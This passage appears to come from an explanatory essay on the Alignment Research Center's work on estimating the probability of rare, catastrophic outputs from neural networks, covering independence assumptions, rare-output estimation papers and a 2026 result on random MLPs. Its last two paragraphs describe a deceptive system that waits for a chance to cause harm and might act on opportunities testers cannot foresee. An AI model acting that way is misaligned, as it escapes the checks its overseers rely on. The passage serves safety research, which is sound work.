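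The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If a single cause produced all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC's own analysis includes a small network that calculates the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the results match. They always do, but a method that models the network one layer at a time misses the correlation between the two results and estimates a 50 per cent chance of a match.

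Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested methods that estimate a rare event's probability by fitting a simple distribution to a network's internal activity and extrapolating from it. These methods did not beat importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines the same task for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and notes that one of the methods can give biased estimates because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activity as independent. The rare event in this research is that the model produces a particular next word or word fragment, which is far simpler to define than a catastrophe.

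The Alignment Research Center (ARC) obtained a stronger result in 2026. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network without running it. Taking N random samples is almost useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's algorithm sometimes came within 30 per cent of the true value for probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N. But the networks had random weights, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks, in which the structure that matters is much more complicated.

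Rough estimates might be enough for ARC's main purpose, because a system that deliberately waits for a chance to cause harm should have a far higher probability of catastrophe than a harmless one. We could still distinguish the two if an estimate were wrong by a large factor. Showing that an agent stays within a budget of 10⁻⁸ per epoch, by contrast, requires an estimate that is accurate or reliably too high.

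Even a perfect estimate would apply only to a specified range of inputs. ARC acknowledges that a deceptive system might act on an opportunity that its testers can't foresee or reproduce, in which case their estimate would miss it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.
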